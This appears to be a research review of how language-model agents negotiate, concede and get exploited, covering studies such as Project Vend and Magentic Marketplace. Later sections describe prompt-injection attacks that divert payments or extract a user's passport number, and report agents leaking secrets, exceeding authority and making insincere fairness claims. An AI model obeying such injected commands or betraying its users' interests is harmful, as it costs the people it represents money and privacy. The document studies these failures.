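Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted did worse than sellers who didn't, and including the negotiations that failed makes their results look even worse. If the scores cover only completed deals, as in the study's other experiment, counting each failure as zero lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller is informed, and the buyer's apparent gain disappears.

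The sellers' written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly. The sellers then moved their offers towards those priorities, and typically gained nothing on their own priorities on the turns when they did so. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature, such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the interior or the type of car did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

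The sellers were conceding rather than being fair, because a fair seller would have asked for something in return. But the buyers were the same model, and they tended to withhold whatever they believed the seller valued. Concession therefore depended on the role as well as the model. This is awkward for a firm that deploys a sales agent, because customers will always meet the agent in the role where it concedes more.

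Cosentino and colleagues also found that the first price proposed predicted the final price well, while the weight either side placed on price hardly predicted it. An opponent who knew this would open first with an extreme figure, though none of the agents had instructions to do so. As a remedy, the researchers had both agents name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. Among informed agents, the seller's score rose only from 0.440 to 0.463, which is within the margin of error, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

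Newer models have some of the same problems. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro negotiate contracts with several terms, such as rent and length of lease. The models failed to uncover each other's hidden preferences, and the best scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards joint gains. This is waste rather than exploitation, because neither side gets the value they miss.

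Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four models with human negotiators and found the models rigid. People adjusted to how much bargaining power they had, while the models opened at the extremes of the range of possible deals and aimed for fixed points whatever their leverage. Such an agent isn't conceding, but it isn't fair either, because its offers ignore the other side's position. The claim that models concede too much therefore fits the chip game and the car sellers, but not language models in general.

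### Equilibrium and other models as benchmarks

None of these experiments pitted a model against an opponent built to beat it. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, does. It uses auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough for the Nash equilibrium to be computed, and compares the models' results with that equilibrium and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. The paper recommends adversarial training and self-play as remedies. (Payoff training, which rewards an agent only for its own gain, is another candidate.)

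The comparison with adversarial opponents matters more here than the comparison with equilibrium. When all the models in a public goods game contribute, they depart from equilibrium, but each earns more as a result. Contributing becomes a weakness only when another member of the group holds back, as happened to GPT-4o in groups with o1.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used other models as the benchmark. Their agents divided a set of items that each side valued differently. The researchers then treated the choice of negotiator as a "meta-game", in which each owner picks an agent to send and the payoffs come from how the agents actually did against each other. The candidates were nine language-model variants, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and some simple fixed strategies.

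An equilibrium of the meta-game is a choice of agents from which no owner gains by switching. With equilibrium as the reference, the researchers measured each agent's regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is how much an owner loses by sending this agent instead of the best one available. Welfare is the combined value the two sides get. A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's items, so this measure detects agents that take too much and leave their counterparts envious, as well as agents that concede too much and end up envious themselves.

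OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and the lowest exploitability, so in this setting an owner did not have to choose between effectiveness and fairness. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, which suggests that an opponent can do well against some of them without being clever. Adding strategic advice to the prompt in steps reduced blatant mistakes.

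GPT-4o's good results seem inconsistent with its concessions in the chip game. The benchmarks partly explain this, because regret in the meta-game compares an agent only with the other candidates. GPT-4o could therefore have the lowest exploitability in the group and still lose a lot to an opponent trained specifically against it.

Greater capability alone may also make an ordinary opponent more dangerous. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 negotiation games, more capable models created larger joint gains and also extracted more from weaker counterparts. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models. Letting a model reason more did not reliably help. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models were no better at negotiating. The studies may disagree because of the games they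 used, since even within the scaling study the effect of a capability gap depended on the game.

### How people treat machine bargainers

The opponent may also be a person who knows he is dealing with a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games with either a human or an AI partner. People expected the AI to cooperate as much as a human would but cooperated with it less, so they were exploiting it rather than defecting out of distrust. In a later study by Karpus and other colleagues, Americans again cooperated less with machines than with people, but Japanese participants treated the two alike.

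An experiment at the University of Osaka suggests that Japanese bargainers don't always do so. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. Players alternated offers for up to three stages, with the first mover making the first and third offers. Each refusal reduced a point's value to 60% of what it had been for the first mover and 40% for the second.

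One group of participants faced other people. A second faced GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. A third also faced GPT-5.4, but the model's points could benefit a person, because half the time a participant's pay depended on what the model had earned in the same role against somebody else.

| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
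|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no beneficiary | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, possible human beneficiary | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered the machine less, and the possibility that a person would benefit from its earnings did not raise the average offer. That possibility made people much more willing to accept low offers from the machine, presumably because a refusal might then cost a person money. An owner who makes it known that an agent bargains for a person can therefore expect more acceptances but not better offers. Participants who faced the AI were also somewhat more likely to report probing for the lowest amount it would accept, although with 26 people in each group the difference was only marginally significant.

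The earlier experiments that Fu and colleagues survey have mixed results. Dvorak and colleagues found that people offer less when a language model makes the responder's decision. Borthakur and colleagues found that people treat an AI less fairly than they treat a person. When the offer comes from an AI, they more often reject getting less than the other side and less often reject getting more. Ozkes and colleagues found little difference overall between human and algorithmic opponents. Chen and Huang found that language-model suppliers mostly did about as well as human suppliers against human retailers, but got higher prices when the retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

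### GPT-5.4 as a responder

The Osaka experiment also tests fairly directly whether GPT-5.4 refuses offers that shortchange it. Outside the live sessions, the researchers gave the model each possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted an offer of 24 points 30% of the time, an offer of 30 points 62% of the time, and nearly every offer of about 39 or more. When it refused, it usually proposed 60 points for the first mover and 40 for itself. After the delay those 40 points are worth 16, so the model loses at least 14 points by refusing an offer of 30. In the live games, 40 of its 41 refusals also lost it points in this way.

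A conceding agent wouldn't do that. But the counteroffers are less generous than they look, because the model's usual one is exactly the lowest that a money-maximising first mover would accept. A first mover who refuses it can claim all 100 points at the last stage, where they are worth 36 to him. To match that at the middle stage, he needs 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36.

The refusals may not come from fairness either. GPT-5.4 begins to accept almost everything at about the point where an offer matches the 40 it would demand for itself next. A model that sometimes forgot that those 40 points would shrink to 16 would behave in much the same way. When the researchers asked the model to explain its own opening offers, nearly three quarters of which were 40, it mostly wrote about discounting and incentives and rarely about equality. (The explanations vary with the game. Yao, Chen and Zhang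 (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that fairness was central to models' written reasoning when they shared network resources or competed as producers.)

The other half of the test, whether the model improves offers that shortchange its counterpart, hardly applies here. If the first mover offers the model 70 and keeps 30, and the model refuses and then agrees to an equal split, the first mover still gets 50 × 0.6 = 30, while the model gets 50 points less than if it had accepted.

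Whatever their cause, the refusals protect the model. The next table shows what a first mover can expect from different offers, assuming he accepts the usual counteroffer, worth 36, whenever GPT-5.4 refuses.

| Opening offer | Chance of acceptance | First mover's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

The best response is an offer in the middle or high 30s, which is about what people offered. GPT-5.4 then gets roughly 13 points less than an equal split, but about 20 more than the 16 it would get in equilibrium play between money-maximisers. The reason for the model's refusals still matters to an opponent, because if they come from a slip about discounting, pointing out the arithmetic might get the model to settle for something closer to 16. In Osaka the players could exchange only numbers, so nobody could try this.

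## Agents asked for money by other agents

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which one agent, the requester, tries to raise money for a cause from another agent, the holder, which has $100. The requester offers nothing in return, so it can rely only on persuasion. Exploitability here is the share of the $100 that the holder gives away.

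The holder's prompt describes the money as lottery winnings. It allows donations and investments that seem reasonable, but tells the holder to prioritize keeping as much as possible. The requester may make up a story and appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but it may not threaten or deceive. Each side writes up to ten messages. A third model reads the holder's replies and deducts any sum they explicitly promise. (This judge was Grok 4.1 Fast, which also played in the tournament and lost the least as a holder. On a random sample of turns its readings differed from those of human annotators by 22 cents on average.)

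### Which side decides the outcome

If a holder gives away $60, the requester may have been persuasive or the holder may have been soft, and a single game can't show which. Sadab and colleagues therefore ran a round robin, in which each of fifteen agents met every other agent several times in both roles, for 1,049 completed games. Since every requester faces the same mix of strong and weak holders, and the reverse, each game can be broken down as

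share given = average + holder effect + requester effect + pairing effect + chance

The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the share given, the requester's identity 2%, and the particular pairing another 3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between repeated games with the same pairing, so the same two agents often got quite different results.

The table shows some of the agents. The last column gives the share of the holder's turns in which its reasoning, which the requester couldn't see, used words that name a persuasion attempt, such as "guilt" or "scam".

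| Agent | Given away as holder | Obtained as requester | Turns naming a persuasion attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0% | 16.6% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.9% | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.6% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.8% | 26.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 21.0% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 42.8% | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to persuade | 83.5% | 19.8% | 3.3% |

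A few extreme agents account for much of the 47%. Three holders lost almost nothing, and two others, which the researchers had trained to persuade, were unusually easy to persuade. Without those five holders and the two trained models as requesters, the split is 22% for the holder and 4% for the requester. The holder still matters more, but the ratio falls from about 25 to about 5 (95% interval 1.4 to 8.9).

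The requester's 2% share of the variance measures how much the outcome depends on which of these fifteen agents asked, not how much asking matters. If every requester could get $90 from one holder and nothing from another, the requester's share would be zero, even though the first holder lost $90 by being asked. All the requesters also worked from nearly the same instructions, and more than half of their messages relied on rapport, gratitude or emotional appeal. An opponent that used a very different approach could do much better than any of them.

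### One person in need or many

Sadab and colleagues also varied the appeal. In half the games the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group caught in a humanitarian crisis. Some studies have found that people give more to a single identified victim, though the finding is disputed. Requesters named an individual in 80% of their messages when raising money for one person and in 44% when raising it for a group.

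Holders gave 19.8% of their money when the appeal was for one person and 22.0% when it was for a group. The researchers could rule out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50, in either direction. Part of the gap came from a technical fault. In 35 of the games about one person, Qwen3-8B's requests failed to arrive and the game ended with no gift. Leaving those games out raises the one-person figure to about 21.2%.

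This is good evidence that the choice between these two appeals makes little difference. It isn't evidence that holders ignore need, because both appeals claimed need, and a holder that responds strongly to need, whoever has it, would also treat them alike. To measure fairness sensitivity, the researchers would have needed a requester that gave no reason, or one that admitted to being comfortably off.

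Other features of the messages did predict the outcome, even after the researchers controlled for the identities of the requester and the holder. Requesters that more often named a dollar figure received more money, as did those that expressed urgency or gratitude. Some of the causation must run the other way, since requesters thank holders that have just given them money, and games with gifts last longer. Seven message features explained 3.6% of the variance beyond what the two identities explained, and Sadab and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what the content of the messages added.

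### The first reply

Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to give away less money overall. Across the fifteen holders, the rank correlation between first-turn refusals and total losses was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Part of this correlation is built in, because money given on the first turn counts towards the total. But it was just as strong when the researchers measured refusals in one half of the games and losses in the other. About twenty opening requests ranked the holders nearly as well as the whole tournament, so an owner could run this short test before putting an agent in charge of a budget.

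The size of the first gift also strongly predicts whether the holder will give away everything. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to do so in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50 and 95% when it was above $50. A requester that knows this can tell early whether to keep asking.

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of opening requests, the lowest rate of any holder, but it gave away just 10.8% overall because its first gifts averaged under $5. A holder can therefore respond to appeals without losing most of its money if it keeps its gifts small. Small gifts limit both what someone can gain from a false appeal and what a person in real need receives.

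### Training holders to give or to refuse

The strongest evidence that these habits come from training is that Sadab and colleagues changed them with further training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades somebody. The dialogues covered ordinary subjects such as charity, health and finance, and contained almost no examples of the assistant declining a request. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% after it. Its average first-turn gift rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

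The training barely improved the model's persuasion. Its average take as a requester rose from 9.1% to 19.8%, but the lower figure includes the 35 games that failed for technical reasons, half of its games in that role. It took about 18% in the other half. A firm that trained a sales agent this way could end up with one that sold no better and gave money to almost anyone who asked. The lack of refusals in the training dialogues is a plausible but unproven cause of the collapse, because Sadab and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on dialogues that included them.

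The researchers then tried the reverse, using distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. They trained Qwen3-4B on 842 replies by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all from games in which those models kept the full $100. Qwen3-4B's losses fell from 95% of its money to 1%. The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate successful requesters, and played the old and new versions against each other.

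| | Original holder gave | Holder trained on refusals gave |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Requester trained on successful appeals | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The original holder gave away so much that a better requester had little left to win. Two other small models, acting as holders, gave the original requester 43.6% and the trained requester 68.0%. So the requester's skill can matter a good deal when the holder neither gives away almost everything nor refuses to move, which one would not expect from the 2% figure.

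The refusing holder faced only the two requesters in the table, neither of which had trained against it, so its 1% loss is a lower bound on its exploitability.

### A perfect score for refusing everyone

A program that answered "no" to every message would match or beat every agent in this tournament, because holders were instructed to keep the money and it would keep all of it. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between holders may reflect how strictly each model follows that instruction, but they did not test a neutral prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave away 30%, may be easy to manipulate, or it may have given more weight to the clause that permits reasonable donations.

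Requesters in the tournament invented the people they described, so no appeal came from anyone in real need, and holders had no evidence to check the stories against. The game therefore measures resistance to requests, but not whether an agent tells fair claims from unfair ones.

Suppose a shop's refund agent receives 100 claims for $100 each, of which 60 are valid. An agent that refuses every claim loses nothing to fraud but denies 60 customers refunds they are owed. An agent that judges 90% of each kind correctly pays 54 valid claims and 4 false ones. It looks worse than Mistral Nemo by the tournament's measure because it gave away 58% of its money, even though only $400 of the $5,800 it paid went to false claims. A test has to include both valid and false claims, and report how often the agent pays each, to distinguish good judgment from blanket refusal.

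The last column of the earlier table suggests that spotting persuasion isn't enough for good judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 named persuasion attempts nearly as often as Grok 4.1 Fast did but gave away far more, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely named one and gave away little. Still, any given holder's odds of giving money were about a third lower on turns when it named an attempt. But honest people in need also appeal to emotion, so an agent that refuses every emotional appeal it notices will turn them away too.

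### Feigned desperation

An older experiment did compare negotiations with and without an appeal. In NegotiationArena, Bianchi and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to fake desperation and "supplicate and beg to get more resources" when negotiating with an ordinary copy. They ran 80 games for each pairing in each of three settings: an ultimatum game with counteroffers, an exchange of resources and a sale. This tactic raised the pleading agent's payoff by 20%. In the ultimatum game, that agent often got more than half, which ordinary second players almost never did.

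The agent may have gained by exploiting sympathy. But the instruction also told it to get more, so some of the gain could have come from higher demands rather than from pity. A better comparison would have been an agent told to ask for just as much in a neutral tone.

The target also had more to lose by refusing than a holder in the later tournament did, because refusing earns nothing in the ultimatum game, while a holder who refuses everyone keeps the full $100. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and their difference is poor evidence that models have become harder to persuade. Bianchi and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so we can infer little from their 20% figure about how current models would respond.

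Later experiments on emotion suggest that pleading is less effective. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, had five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, haggle over 350 real products. A prompt gave each buyer and seller an emotion or left it neutral. Sellers cut their price by an average of 8.3% of the retail price per round for sad buyers, compared with 6.3% for neutral buyers, but sad buyers closed far fewer deals. The last column below multiplies the deal rate by the average discount to roughly estimate the discount a buyer could expect from a negotiation.

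| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount in a deal | Expected discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |

All the deal rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half the negotiations. Sellers did make concessions to sad buyers, but the buyers, who had the final say, walked away or kept haggling until time ran out. The prompt had changed the buyers' decisions as well as their tone. An opponent that only pretended to be sad, and accepted the better price when offered it, might do better than these buyers.

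Sad debtors did not reliably gain from their sadness either. *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu et al., 2025) had models negotiate repayment dates for overdue business loans. When GPT-4o-mini was the creditor, ordinary debtors ended up with 3.6 times as long to pay as it had first proposed and sad debtors with 4.1 times as long, a difference far smaller than the margins of error. When the creditor was a smaller model, DeepSeek-7B, sad debtors reached an agreement less often than ordinary ones, and those who did got less extra time.

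A fixed emotion may be a clumsy tactic. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose among 28 emotions at each point in a negotiation and put the chosen one into words. It scored 72 out of 100 in debt negotiations, counting failures as zero, compared with 9 for the untrained model and 38 for a version with similar training but no emotional cues. The trained model also did well against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which it had not faced in training, but scored only 13 against a much smaller counterpart. The training gave no advantage in a disaster-rescue scenario. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 test cases. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an opponent that has learned which emotions to display. *EvoEmo* (2025), which evolved sequences of emotions for price negotiations, also found that they significantly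 changed the outcome.

### Checking a claim

Appeals to fairness are as easy to make as appeals to pity, and models make them readily. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a classifier found public appeals to fairness combined with self-interested private reasoning in about 56% of the turns it labelled. This means an agent learns very little from hearing the word "fair", even though a seller who wants more money may also be right that a price is unfair.

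Some agents dispute such claims. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining agent for GLEE, a set of economic games played in language. When an opponent called its own offer fair, the agent objected that a 70% share was not fair and proposed a compromise. In another game, the opponent said it was taking slightly less than half. The agent dismissed this too, citing a "proven negotiation protocol" that supposedly entitled the agent to a particular sum. Unlike the first reply, which checks the claim against the numbers, the second could be used against any claim, true or false, and is closer to the tournament's blanket refusals.

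Whether an agent can check a claim depends on what it can see. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) illustrates this with two transcripts. In one, two GPT-5.1 agents traded with full information, and one challenged the other's claim about fairness. In the other, a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had the least information the experiment allowed, and one of them publicly made a false claim about costs that contradicted its private reasoning. Even a more sceptical listener could not have checked that claim.

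Debt collection is a good test of judgment because a collector can't succeed by refusing every plea for more time. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), the collector's prompt warns that debtors may exaggerate their difficulties and tells the collector to keep repayments affordable while limiting the lender's loss. Long, Liu and colleagues report that the study found models conceded more than human negotiators did. They also argue that models can't tell real distress from strategic distress, but the debtors in their own experiment were all models playing a part, so none of the distress was real.

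A collector that can ask for bank statements has a way to distinguish debtors who can't pay from those who pretend they can't, at least until debtors learn which documents it accepts. After that, a dishonest debtor will submit a forged statement if a convincing one costs less than the extra time to pay is worth, and the collector will have to judge whether the documents are authentic.

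## Agents trading on behalf of people

A person who has an agent trade for them usually sees only the finished deal, and has to judge from the price whether the agent did well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well people can make that judgment in a market for its employees' belongings.

### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agents should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat system without consulting the employees.

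Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that employees handed over the goods their agents had traded. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after a final survey.

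Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different agents got for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. The agents chose which deals to make, so these averages may overstate Opus's advantage if it also found better opportunities.

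Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby for $40 and came down to $35. The opening prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, and opening prices also predicted final prices in the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied. A low opening price costs the owner money whether or not the agent cares about fairness, so these sales don't show that Opus exploited a sense of fairness in Haiku.

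Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one, but this made no detectable difference. Items from sellers who wanted a tough agent sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted a tough agent didn't pay less either. Friendliness therefore had no measurable cost, although the agents were negotiating with those of their owners' colleagues, and none had been built to exploit friendliness.

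### Why people didn't notice the loss

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

People may give these ratings sincerely without noticing that they lost money, because many different prices for a used item look fair. Suppose a seller would part with a lamp for $10 and a buyer would pay up to $30, and neither knows the other's limit. At $20, each gains $10. If a weaker agent sells the lamp for $17.50, the seller still gets well above her minimum, and the price looks ordinary. But she gains only $7.50, a quarter less than she would from an equal split. To notice, she would need to know the buyer's limit or the price a better agent would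 have got.

Participants in Project Deal did have that second kind of information, since the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer the market where they got the snowboard they wanted to the one where they paid less. In ordinary use, people would see only one result and have even less information to judge it by.

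The average ratings are also uninformative because opposite ratings cancel out. If people rated half of the deals 2 because they seemed unfair to one side, and the other half 6 because they seemed unfair to the other, the average would still be 4.

The sums were also easy to overlook. In the real market each person took part in about five deals, so at those price differences a weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14. A firm making a thousand purchases through the weaker agent would lose about $2,450, and its staff might find every invoice reasonable. Complaints about unfair prices are therefore a poor way to detect exploitation. An owner would learn more by having different agents negotiate over the same goods and comparing the prices, as Anthropic did.

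Project Deal can't show how large the losses might become. The participants were coworkers who volunteered and spent the company's money, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The price gap between the two models comes from this friendly setting, and an opponent that had learned Haiku's habits might have taken much more from it.

Anthropic followed up with a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices traded books through agents. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on only 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that misjudges its owner's tastes can get her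 a book she doesn't want at a low price, and asking whether the price was fair won't reveal the mistake.

### A shop with returning customers

Anthropic's employees were much less gentle with an agent when they were its customers. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat, and customers could come back and try again.

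Customers talked Claude into providing many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One customer questioned offering Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. (Such a discount turns a profit into a loss on anything with a markup of less than a third.) Claude agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Regular customers probably learned that a refusal wouldn't last.

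Appeals to equal treatment may have played some part in Claude's price cuts. After Claude had issued discount codes, many other customers got it to lower prices it had already quoted them, on the basis of those discounts. An argument from equal treatment would have this effect, because each discount gives other customers grounds to ask for the same. But Anthropic doesn't quote any customer making this argument, and it suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests of any kind.

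Claude's other mistakes support that suspicion, or at least suggest that it was generally bad at business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. A concern for fairness doesn't explain turning down $85 of profit from a willing buyer. An experimenter could isolate the role of equal treatment by having some customers ask for a discount without giving a reason, and others ask for the same discount on the grounds that a colleague had received one.

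### What the safeguards changed

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the shopkeeper better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also appointed a second Claude agent as chief executive, with authority over pricing and other financial decisions.

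After the chief executive's appointment, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The chief executive refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more per sale than a discount did.

Anthropic doesn't publish the starting numbers, but an example shows how little such a change might save. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and gives ten 25% discounts for every full refund. The discounts cost it $25 and the refund $10, for a total of $35. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, two discounts cost $5 and three refunds cost $30, so the shop still loses $35 despite the large fall in discounts.

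The shop became more profitable. Anthropic attributes much of this to a rule requiring the shopkeeper to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and says better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. It doubts that the chief executive helped, since that agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. The customers had also grown tired of asking for deals. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

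The shopkeeper remained easy to deceive. One employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claude believed it without evidence. Anthropic says the models approach business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The company then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their own newsroom. According to *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, the journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Losses of a few dollars per item among friendly colleagues are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will lose to people trying to get things for free.

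### Persuasion and injected instructions

Some ways to get money out of an agent don't depend on its attitude to fairness. In a prompt injection, an opponent hides a command in text the agent will read, such as a product description, and makes it look like an order from the agent's owner or the system it runs on. An agent that never makes concessions for fairness could still obey it. Persuasion instead gives the agent a reason to concede, such as that a price is unfair or that another customer paid less. A filter that removes hidden commands would not stop a customer from truthfully mentioning a colleague's discount.

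Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested both kinds of attack in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors that met their needs at the lowest price, and agents for businesses answered their questions and made offers. The researchers describe six manipulation strategies, but one of these is an honest description for comparison. The other five were:

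- fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants
- a hidden command to choose this business first
- a hidden "emergency" message that competitors were under investigation and the agent must not contact them

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency message in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to both persuasion and hidden commands, and the commands often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Gemini withstood fake credentials and reviews better than a forged command, which illustrates why the two kinds of attack need separate tests. The two kinds overlap somewhat, though, because the emergency message also contained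 false claims about competitors, so an agent might have avoided those competitors out of caution rather than obedience.

None of the three persuasion tactics appeals to fairness. They test whether false claims about quality, popularity or danger sway an agent. A model that is not swayed by a fake Michelin listing might still give in to a customer who pleads for equal treatment.

Bansal and colleagues also found a weakness that sellers can exploit without deception. Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Competing offers are one of the few things that can reveal a high price, so an agent that accepts the first offer loses its best chance to notice that it is overpaying. When the number of businesses in the search results rose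 from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Faithful representation

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which evaluates an agent's conduct as well as the price it gets. The agent negotiates for a simulated user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. The user sets a limit the agent may not go beyond and a range in which it must ask before agreeing. The agent also has private facts about the user that it should not reveal. It represents the user faithfully if it reaches a deal within the limit whenever one is possible, walks away when none is, and doesn't exceed its authority or reveal the user's limit or other secrets.

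The 17 open models that Liu tested managed this in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A simple hand-written program managed it in 92%, though its author knew how the test's scenarios worked. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty, such as revealing a secret. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the user still got a better deal than her limit, so someone who saw only the final terms might have been satisfied.

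The opponent followed a script, so Liu could repeat each negotiation with a different tactic. When the opponent was cooperative, models represented their users faithfully 38% of the time on average. The table shows how each tactic changed that rate and the share of negotiations with a breach.

| Opponent's tactic | Change in faithful representation | Change in negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|---|
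| Very low opening offer, slow concessions | −7 points | +6 points |
| False claim that an offer is final | −9 points | +3 points |
| Pretext for private information | −3 points | +4 points |
| False deadline | 0 points | +1 point |
| Invented legal or policy limit | +1 point | 0 points |
| Injected instruction | −12 points | +16 points |

Injected instructions did the most damage on average, though not against every model. In one case, a message posing as an automated compliance check asked for a customer's passport number and address, and the agent supplied both. The tactic closest to a fairness argument was inventing a limit, because "our policy allows no more than this" implies that everybody gets the same terms. It had no measurable effect on average, which is mildly reassuring, but the test included no direct appeal to fairness or hardship.

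Resisting injection was also a separate skill from protecting the user's interests. Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google, followed injected instructions in 5% of the negotiations that contained them, the lowest rate of any model, but it told the opponent its user's limit in 32% of all negotiations.

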